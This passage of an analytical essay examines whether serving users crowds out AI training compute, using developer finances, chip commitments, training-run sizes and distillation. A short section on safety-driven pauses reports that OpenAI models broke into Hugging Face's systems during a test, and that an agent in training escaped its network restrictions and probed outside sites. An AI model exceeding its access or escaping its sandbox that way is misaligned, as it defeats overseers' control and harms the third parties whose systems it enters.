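Training and inference can also be complements instead of substitutes. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, studies a simple linear model trained on N examples. It gets k attempts at each problem and succeeds if a perfect checker accepts any of them. The failure rate is approximately

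$$\text{failure} \approx P(N)\,k^{-b(N)}$$

With more training, P falls and b rises, until b reaches a ceiling set by how many very hard problems the data contain. Cutting failures tenfold takes 100 times as many attempts when b is 0.5, 10 times as many when b is 1, and about 3 times as many when b is 2. Training therefore makes each attempt more useful, which matters more to a developer with many users. Levi's rule is to train until b is near its ceiling, then use further compute for more attempts.

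Heavy use strengthens the case for training if frontier models are still below the ceiling, but additional chips are better used for serving if they have reached it. Nobody knows whether frontier agents have reached it. The mathematics covers retraining only the last layer of a network, and real checkers make mistakes. Levi checked the mathematics in simulations and on two small datasets, one of images that people label differently and one of school mathematics problems.

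### From revenue to capital

Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, according to Parekh. Revenue in the second quarter was up 1,368 percent from a year earlier, while compute costs were up 300 percent. Spending rose to about 58 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter, when the company bought $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute.

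A developer can improve this ratio by cutting research, but Anthropic didn't. Kahn reports that serving customers cost it $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, 135 percent more than a year earlier. The rest of the compute bill, which was mostly research, grew about fivefold, from $1.3 billion to $6.5 billion. (Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for research computing, but that exceeds the whole compute bill, so it probably includes salaries and other costs.)

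Each dollar of serving compute therefore brought in about $6.80. After paying for that compute, Anthropic had $13.9 billion left, more than twice what it spent on compute for everything else. On average, customers paid for both the chips that served them and the research chips. The third-quarter operating loss of $567 million does little to change this, because it included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, as Rijo reports. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

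Anthropic got far more cash from investors than from customers in the first half of 2026. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion, and its financing brought in $110.8 billion. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion in total and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to pay for more than three years of compute at the third quarter's rate. Mowshowitz concludes that the company has spent very little money. By the middle of the year it had enough money but could not find enough chips to buy, so more revenue from customers would have done little to get its researchers chips sooner.

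Serving still helped to raise the capital, because investors expect future users to pay for it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, offered 801 million new shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $62.5 billion before fees.

OpenAI depended on investors even more. In 2025 it earned about $13 billion in revenue and spent about $8 billion on serving, so each dollar of serving compute brought in about $1.60. The remaining $5 billion could not have covered the roughly $8 billion it spent on research compute.

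Compute spending has nevertheless grown quickly at both companies, about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's growth shows that a developer can expand for years without large profits from serving, as long as investors believe the profits will come.

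### Borrowing against users who have not arrived

In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt financing for the project. Lenders committed much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped.

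The largest part, $34.5 billion, is for more than 1 gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. AI XPV Platform, a company created for the deal, borrows from investors to buy the systems, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the investors from the rent. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which benefits from TPU sales, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the systems. Broadcom then covers any remaining shortfall on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion.

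Investors accepted 5.75 percent interest on $24 billion of the debt that Broadcom supports, but demanded 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion it doesn't support. The difference overstates the value of Broadcom's support, because the lenders without it are also repaid last. Still, those lenders accepted Anthropic's rent and the racks as their only security.

Data centres have a similar arrangement. Companies set up to build data centres at five sites borrowed about $15.2 billion for 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the buildings and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

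Such deals let a developer order chips before it has the revenue to pay for them, which weakens P4 considerably. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Broadcom and the lenders want to extend the scheme to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, for OpenAI as well as Anthropic. But the evidence comes from one borrower, Anthropic, whose annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion to more than $47 billion in the five months after the end of 2025. Lenders might be less generous after a bad year. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic's ability to pay and the resale value of the racks would probably both fall.

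### How much Anthropic has committed to spend

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments differ by almost $400 billion. The earliest is in The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, and the latest is in EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). *Can AI Revenue Growth Pay for a $637 Billion Compute Tab?*, an AI-assisted article in The Culled Criterion, gives one of the totals in between.

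| Total | Published in 2026 | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $517 billion | September | Deals signed over 11 months | The Information |
| $530 billion | 16 October | Data-centre leasing deals | Parekh |
| $542–567 billion | 26 October | $417 billion starting in 2026–27, the rest in 2028–31 | Forlini |
| $637 billion | 26 October | Seven providers; $206 billion is a maximum or payable on delivery | The Culled Criterion |
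| Up to $750 billion | 26 October | At least $475 billion of cloud purchases, plus chip leases | Kahn |
| About $800 billion | 28 October | Deals by partner, including $161 billion of TPU leases | Parekh |
| $895.4 billion | 3 November | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after 30 September | Rijo |
| $900.9 billion | 14 November | The same, from a later filing | EconoTimes |

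Some of the increase comes from new contracts, which Anthropic kept signing while it prepared its share offering. The October figures describe the same prospectus or appeared within days of it, so most of the spread among them must come from differences in what they include. The lower ones leave out some chip leases or later capacity. Anthropic began signing contracts for Anthropic Direct around the end of September, and the $125.2 billion of rent for it could account for much of the final jump.

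Other companies will own nearly all of this equipment. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by the end of June Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Anthropic itself spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year.

The commitments also differ in how firm they are. By Sean's account, Anthropic owes its three main cloud suppliers $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Microsoft's part of this is $44.9 billion, Amazon's is $110.0 billion, and Google's is the largest at $121.3 billion. Cape Fear Advisors counts another $213.8 billion that depends on a supplier's financing, buildings or approvals, or that one side can terminate.

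For the next training run, the due dates of Anthropic's compute commitments matter more than their total. Only $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls due from 2031 to 2045. Anthropic spent about $21 billion on compute in the year to September 2026, so another fourfold increase would take about $85 billion. The $70.7 billion already under contract would cover most of that.

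### How long replacement chips take

Anthropic announced its infrastructure plan in November 2025. The first TPU racks were arriving by August 2026, and lenders expected to have paid out about $24 billion by the summer of 2027, so the chips are arriving about nine to twenty months after the announcement. A training run planned for the spring of 2026, when Anthropic was limiting its users, could not have used them.

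A company can get access to existing chips much faster than to new ones. Anthropic signed its first agreement with SpaceX in May 2026, about two months after tightening its usage limits.

The shortage resulted partly from Amodei's caution about buying chips. At a conference in December 2025, he said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, EconoTimes reports. A company that bought only enough chips for that scenario would expect to run short about nine times out of ten. Anthropic also hadn't expected so much demand for Claude Code and Cowork, its agent for office work, according to The Information.

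Under the contracts that followed, capacity should grow fastest at first. Parekh gives 1.4 gigawatts for 2025, 5 for 2026, 9.5 for 2027 and more than 15 for 2028. Unless Anthropic signs more deals, capacity would grow 3.6-fold in the first year, 1.9-fold in the second and about 1.6-fold in the third. He puts the value of switching on capacity a month early at $1.3 billion, so Anthropic has a strong reason to press its suppliers.

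### When serving adds to research compute

A two-year example shows the combined effect of revenue and delay on training compute. The hypothetical developer again gives users 1.0 million of its 2.0 million chips instead of the planned 0.3 million, and it can't add any chips during the first year. The extra users stay for the second year, when the developer spends half of their first-year payments on renting more chips. Half is close to the share of revenue that Anthropic spent on compute in 2026.

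If r is the revenue per dollar of serving compute, and p is the rent in the second year divided by the rent in the first, then

$$\text{extra chips in year two} = \frac{0.5\,r}{p} \times 0.7 \text{ million}$$

Research gains chips in the second year if 0.5r/p is above 1, and over the two years combined if 0.5r/p is above 2. The table gives changes in millions of chips, compared with weak demand.

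| Case | Extra chips in year two | Research in year one | Research in year two | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of $6 per dollar of serving compute | 2.1 | −0.7 | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| Revenue of $6, rents double | 1.05 | −0.7 | +0.35 | −0.35 |
| Revenue of $6, chips arrive after year two | 0 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| Revenue of $4 | 1.4 | −0.7 | +0.7 | 0 |
| Revenue of $4, lenders match every dollar | 2.8 | −0.7 | +2.1 | +1.4 |
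| Revenue of $1.60 | 0.56 | −0.7 | −0.14 | −0.84 |

Research loses 0.7 million chips in the first year in every row, but a training run in the second year could be much larger. In the first row, research would have 3.1 million chips that year instead of 1.7 million.

Anthropic's average for the first half of 2026 was a little better than the $6 cases, and OpenAI's for 2025 matched the last row. But averages can mislead, because the example depends on what the additional users pay, and a surge of free users brings in almost no revenue at first.

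Anthropic's margin may also have shrunk since June. If all its short-term compute in the third quarter served customers, each dollar spent on serving compute brought in at most $3.40. Research would still gain in the second year if rents stayed the same, but a rent increase of more than 70 percent would eliminate that gain. B200 rents rose almost 50 percent in the three months to late November.

### Many buyers and one supply of chips

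The example assumes that somebody has chips to rent. Suppose instead that no spare chips exist and two identical developers win equally profitable users in the same year. Each tries to spend its new revenue on compute, but rents rise until they absorb the money, and both end the year with the chips they started with. Both now have fewer chips for research because some are serving the new users. Either developer would have gained more research chips than it gave up if the other had not won new users too.

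Developers have largely avoided this so far by getting chips from others, such as SpaceX, which rents Anthropic chips it could have used to train Grok. But across the industry, revenue has to pay for new factories, power plants and buildings. Companies already spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, and Epoch AI says that speeding up production enough for frontier developers to keep growing at their recent pace would require dramatic economic changes. clawdbytes (2026), a machine-written summary of the Epoch AI article, says that the largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70 percent a year. Fourfold growth in compute would require that spending to more than double every year from 2027.

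High rents encourage suppliers to build more capacity, so both developers in the example may get more chips a year or two later. P4 is therefore more likely to hold across the industry than for one successful company, but mainly while supply catches up.

### If demand fell

The contracts that let Anthropic grow could also hurt its research. Anthropic told investors it must expand revenue "rapidly" to meet its commitments, and that it expects its growth rate to decline. Kahn reports that customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future purchases as of June 2026, although Anthropic has been offering them discounts for long contracts with minimum payments.

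If revenue stayed at the third quarter's level, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion a year. The $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 would use up all of it. From then until the end of 2030, payments would average about $117 billion a year. The cash Anthropic held in June would cover the gap between revenue and payments for roughly two and a half years after September 2027. This estimate excludes salaries and other costs, as well as the proceeds of the share offering.

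Research might gain compute for a while by using the chips that customers no longer needed. It would lose compute later, when the company stopped ordering chips, sublet some of those it had, or could no longer afford the staff to use them.

Anthropic could cut its SpaceX contracts fastest. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that it could leave the first by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May, before much of the replacement capacity arrives. That would save about $3.1 billion a month, but Anthropic would give up Colossus 1, which is large enough for pretraining.

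## Whether serving limits the next training run

Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly what a developer needs to complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. At the end of 2025, the five largest developers could each have done such a run even with half their chips serving users, though it would have been tight for xAI. A run ten times larger would have been too big for any of them, even with no chips serving users. When serving takes compute from research, developers are likely to cut back on experiments well before they cut back on the final training run.

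### How many chips a run needs

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilisation, the number of H100-equivalents needed for 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) is

$$\frac{10^{27}}{10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 8.64 \times 10^{6}} \approx 290{,}000$$

Forty percent is optimistic, since it is above the range Denain and Wu assume even for pretraining. The run would need about 460,000 H100-equivalents at 25 percent and about 1.2 million at 10 percent, a plausible figure for reinforcement learning. Training partly with 8-bit numbers would reduce the count.

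The table compares the 290,000 with Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute each of the five largest developers had at the end of 2025, including about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI. The last column assumes that half of each developer's compute was serving users, which is close to the estimate for OpenAI but only an assumption for the others.

| Developer | Share of all its chips | Share of its research chips |
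|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 17% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 18% | 37% |
| Anthropic | 24% | 49% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 29% | 58% |
| xAI | 46% | 91% |

OpenAI could also have afforded the run. It would have cost about $1.4 billion at $1.95 per H100-equivalent per hour, Epoch AI's middle estimate of Anthropic's costs in 2024. At the rent Anthropic pays for Colossus 1, it would have cost about $4 billion, or 8 percent of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

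Training a flagship model in 2026 probably takes about 10²⁷ FLOP. Brockman said Astra was OpenAI's first model to use more than 100,000 GPUs. If those were Blackwell chips, each with about 2.4 times the computing power of an H100, running them for 100 days at 40 percent utilisation would give roughly 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The chip type, duration and utilisation are guesses, so the true figure could easily be half or double that.

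### A run ten times larger

A training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would need 2.9 million H100-equivalents for 100 days. Some forecasts put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. Epoch AI takes this to mean about four times as much computing power as a year earlier. For OpenAI, that would be about 7 million H100-equivalents, and the run would use 42 percent of them.

In this case, serving users could limit the training run. If serving took half the fleet, the run would need 83 percent of the remaining chips, leaving few for experiments. If serving took more than 58 percent, the run couldn't finish in 100 days. The conflict might not last long, because OpenAI has forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. With 12 gigawatts, at about a million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, the run would need less than a quarter of the fleet.

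But the developer would also need enough chips in one place, or very fast links between sites. At the same conversion rate, the run would draw nearly 3 gigawatts, whereas OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts across all its data centres at the end of 2025. SpaceX has been aiming to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Even if all of those chips worked on the run instead of serving users or tenants, the run would take almost seven months. Moving Grok's users elsewhere, as Musk wants to do, would free chips at Colossus 2 but wouldn't make the site bigger.

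Developers may also run short of good text for pretraining, or of reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks with a reliable way to score attempts. Moving chips from serving users to training wouldn't help with either shortage.

### Final runs as a share of research

Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. To find out whether other companies were similar, Denain and Wu took twelve months of research compute spending from the prospectuses of MiniMax and Z.ai. They matched it to the models each company released in the twelve months starting a quarter later, because developers pay for training before a model comes out. They then converted each model's training compute into money:

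$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{top speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 and repeated the calculation 50,000 times, varying the price and utilisation rate. Each repetition used the same price for every model, so if the assumed range is wrong, the errors don't cancel out across models.

| Developer | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
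|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| MiniMax without its Hailuo video models | $141 million | 12.2% |

The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the estimate is 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. That estimate is probably too low, because Denain and Wu removed the cost of training Hailuo but not the cost of the experiments behind it. Z.ai's share may be too high, because its research spending includes fees to outside suppliers but not the cost of servers it owns or leases.

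OpenAI's share depends on an accounting assumption, which Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains in a note. Reports put training compute at $3 billion and "research compute amortization", a yearly charge that spreads an earlier cost over several years, at $1 billion. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the original cost $2 billion and the total $5 billion. If OpenAI spread the cost over four years, the total would be $7 billion and the share about 7 percent.

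If final training runs took a tenth of its research compute, the hypothetical developer that lost 0.7 million of its 1.7 million research chips could keep those runs intact by cutting its other research compute by 46 percent. If they took 23 percent, the cut would have to be 53 percent.

A lab has less room while a training run is under way, because a run that uses 10 percent of a year's research compute in 100 days occupies 37 percent of the research chips for that time. The percentages from past runs may not apply to larger ones either. If OpenAI's fleet grew steadily to 7 million H100-equivalents during 2026 and half of it went to research, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would use about 4 percent of the year's research compute, and a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would use about 42 percent.

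Cutting experiments in half could also make the final run worse. Some improvements to models, such as the transformer design that nearly all language models use, save more compute the larger the model is. Developers therefore need expensive tests to find out which ideas work at full scale, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out. Experiments seem hard to do without, since MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on them than on final runs, even though they can copy a good deal from the leading developers.

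### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had used about 100 times as much training compute for each new numbered generation of GPT as for the one before. The final training run for GPT-5, released in August 2025, very probably used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5, released that February, though the exact amounts are uncertain. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop in total, because OpenAI was spending more on research by then.

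Before reasoning models, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. Around September 2024, new reinforcement-learning methods made the later training far more effective, so a model could perform as well with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's example, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further. With the new methods, an equally good model would cost $20 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further. The tenfold reduction is a rough estimate and varies between benchmarks.

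OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, presumably with even better results. Epoch AI suggests several reasons why it didn't, only some of which involve users.

| Explanation | Crowding out? |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning gave more improvement per dollar than pretraining | No |
| Rivals were ahead at coding, so OpenAI was in a hurry | No |
| OpenAI lacked suitable data for more reinforcement learning | No |
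| OpenAI lacked compute for the necessary experiments | Yes, if the missing chips were serving users |
| A larger model would have cost too much to serve | Yes, if OpenAI used less training compute for this reason |

Some evidence suggests that users contributed to the shortage of experimental compute. OpenAI lent research chips to its image generator in the spring of 2025, between the two releases, which may have delayed some experiments for GPT-5. But Altman described such loans as temporary, and OpenAI's research spending rose by more than half that year. Such a loan might have delayed GPT-5 a little, but it can hardly explain why the final run was smaller than the one before.

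GPT-4.5 was hard to serve because OpenAI didn't have enough chips to offer it to all its subscribers at once. Still, Epoch AI considers it unclear how much serving costs influenced the design of GPT-5. OpenAI could have trained a larger model and used it to teach a smaller, cheaper one for the public, a technique called distillation.

Other developers did much the same as OpenAI. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest runs grew about fivefold a year, a rate that would compound to 56-fold over that period. Better reinforcement learning could explain why so many developers limited their training compute at the same time, but so could the cost of serving, which they all faced.

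Later events favour reinforcement learning as the main explanation for why GPT-5 was small. If serving costs had kept it small, the growth of agents should have kept its successor small too. Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months, and further increases would then add much more to the total. GPT-6 Astra used more GPUs than any earlier OpenAI model, which is consistent with the prediction, although the number of GPUs alone doesn't determine total compute.

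### Models that cost too much to serve

Serving can also limit a model's size without taking any chips from research. A provider has to spread a very large model over many closely linked chips, because the weights and the users' caches won't fit in the memory of a few. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, argues that this has put OpenAI at a disadvantage, because the compute available for pretraining in 2026 justifies larger flagship models than OpenAI can serve to all its users. Google and Anthropic can serve models of that size with Google's Ironwood TPUs. Nesov expects OpenAI to catch up only when it has enough of Nvidia's NVL576 systems, most of which he thinks will arrive in 2029.

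This is an informed outsider's argument, and OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its models, but it is consistent with what Brockman said about not making models as big as possible. Keeping models smaller would count as crowding out if OpenAI used less compute for training as a result. It might not have, because a developer can train a smaller model on more text, or do more reinforcement learning, and use just as much compute.

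Distillation offers another way round the problem, up to a point. DeepSeek used the output of its R1 model, which has 37 billion active parameters, to train several smaller ones. Epoch AI gives their scores on three tests: AIME, a hard mathematics contest for school students; MATH, a set of easier problems; and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
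|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Excluding attention, the medium model needs about a fifth as much arithmetic per token as R1. It performs slightly worse on the easier problems and much worse on the hard ones. OpenAI's smaller models seem to lose less performance. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, although the mini models do worse on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge. A developer can therefore train a model that is too expensive for most users and still earn money from it through a smaller version, but some customers will want the original.

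When large models have proved expensive to serve, developers have restricted access to them. Anthropic planned to make Claude Mythos more efficient before its general release. Heavy use of Astra after its release left OpenAI so short of compute that it temporarily stopped selling new $200 subscriptions, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Both companies had already trained these models, and customers had to wait.

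A company may delay a release for reasons other than high serving costs. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model was more persistent at completing tasks and the company worried about unauthorised behaviour.

### Runs delayed for safety

Safety was also a reason for the training delays that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the second half of 2026. In July, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, reports that early tests also suggested Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety rules. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks.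 Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer while smaller runs continued.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent in training got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The pause also covered evaluation and any internal inference in which models used tools, but ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI decided to begin a new run with more safeguards rather than restart the affected one, so it lost some of the compute it had already used as well as the time. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expects to pause again as AI develops.

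The timing provides a rough test of whether serving users was limiting OpenAI's training. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was waiting for better safeguards. By 11 September OpenAI was turning away new $200 subscribers because it was short of compute. It may have moved the chips intended for the run to users and still not had enough, or kept them for other research and left users short. Neither possibility fits the idea that serving held up the run. However, OpenAI may not yet have set aside any chips for the run, in which case the pause freed none.

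Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The main purpose of the delay was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei added that no incident had prompted it.

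He wrote "primarily", so there may have been other reasons. At Colossus 1's rent, six weeks' use of 290,000 H100-equivalents is worth about $1.7 billion. That would be a useful saving for a company that had just spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in one quarter. Companies also have an interest in blaming a delay on caution rather than poor planning. But Anthropic had already been open about its shortage of compute, and there is no direct evidence that the shortage contributed to this delay.

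Any delay that serving could plausibly cause would be much shorter than six weeks. Under the square-root rule in Gan's model, a developer would have to lose 23 percent of its research compute throughout a ten-month project to finish six weeks late.

Safety rules may delay more training runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary changes were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

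Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers slow down by giving more of their compute to users. Companies would log the chip-hours used by every job and publish the totals. In their invented example, a slowdown cuts the share of compute spent on making models more capable from 66 percent to 20 percent, and 51 percent goes to serving customers. They warn that companies could cheat under the basic version, but think stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If developers adopted the plan, serving's share would rise because they had chosen to train less, and anyone looking only at the split could mistake this for customer demand crowding out training. The logs would give outsiders much better evidence about crowding out than they have now.

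### Developers with few chips

The largest developers can choose between a frontier run and serving more users, but most others have too little compute for the run. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. At 40 percent utilisation, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 700 million H100-hours, which would cost about $1.4 billion at $2 an hour. MiniMax's whole research budget for a year would have paid for a tenth of that, and Z.ai's for about 15 percent. Even if MiniMax had stopped serving users and put that money towards the run as well, it could have paid for only about 14 percent.

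The comparison is a little unfair, because these companies don't need runs of that size to make good models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It guesses that OpenAI used ten times as much for o1, which R1 nearly matched on some benchmarks.

Serving could become a greater burden for Chinese developers as they gain customers. American export controls limit how many advanced chips they can buy, so a successful product may bring in revenue that they can't easily turn into compute. Serving would then need more compute while their total supply barely grew. They can partly get around this by renting chips abroad, and some smuggle chips in. They can also publish a model's weights and let other companies serve it, as many have done, but they then give up most of the revenue.

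These developers have also used a rival's serving to generate training data. Denain and Wu report that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. Epoch AI estimates that these may have come to 100 billion tokens, whereas about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. Some of Anthropic's serving chips were therefore producing training data for MiniMax, but neither company's accounts showed this as research compute. Epoch AI thinks distillation can make up for a several-fold gap in compute, but probably not a tenfold one.

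### Agents that do research

Developers can run as many copies of their internal research agents as they have chips for, around the clock. This takes chips away from experiments and training, as serving does, but the agents, unlike serving, are meant to speed up the next model.

Whether it does depends on how much faster the agents make everyone else's work. Suppose agents take a fraction a of research compute, and research speed rises with the square root of the compute that remains. The agents then have to speed up research by at least

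$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-a}} - 1$$

to make up for the chips they use. If they take 10 percent of research compute, the break-even gain is about 5 percent. At 20 percent it is 12 percent, and at 50 percent it is 41 percent.

Agents could pass these thresholds by making the chips more productive. If they helped engineers raise utilisation from 35 to 40 percent, the run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 41,000 fewer H100-equivalents. They are less useful when researchers already have more ideas than they can test, because they then propose more experiments while leaving fewer chips to run them on. Chan and colleagues expect at least some speed-up, but warn that compute bottlenecks and the difficulty of fitting agents into existing work could limit it.

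In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, and expected them to become so within a few years. By November, Amodei was proposing legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. If agents become that useful, developers will have a strong reason to take chips away from serving customers. An hour of compute sold to a customer earns money once, but an hour spent on a successful research agent could make every later training run cheaper or better.

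Research agents and customers often both need fast inference from the newest model. When that is scarce, a surge in users could slow research by leaving staff with fewer agents, even if the developer takes no compute from its training cluster. To detect this, Chan and colleagues' proposed record of compute use would have to separate agents working for staff from agents working for customers.
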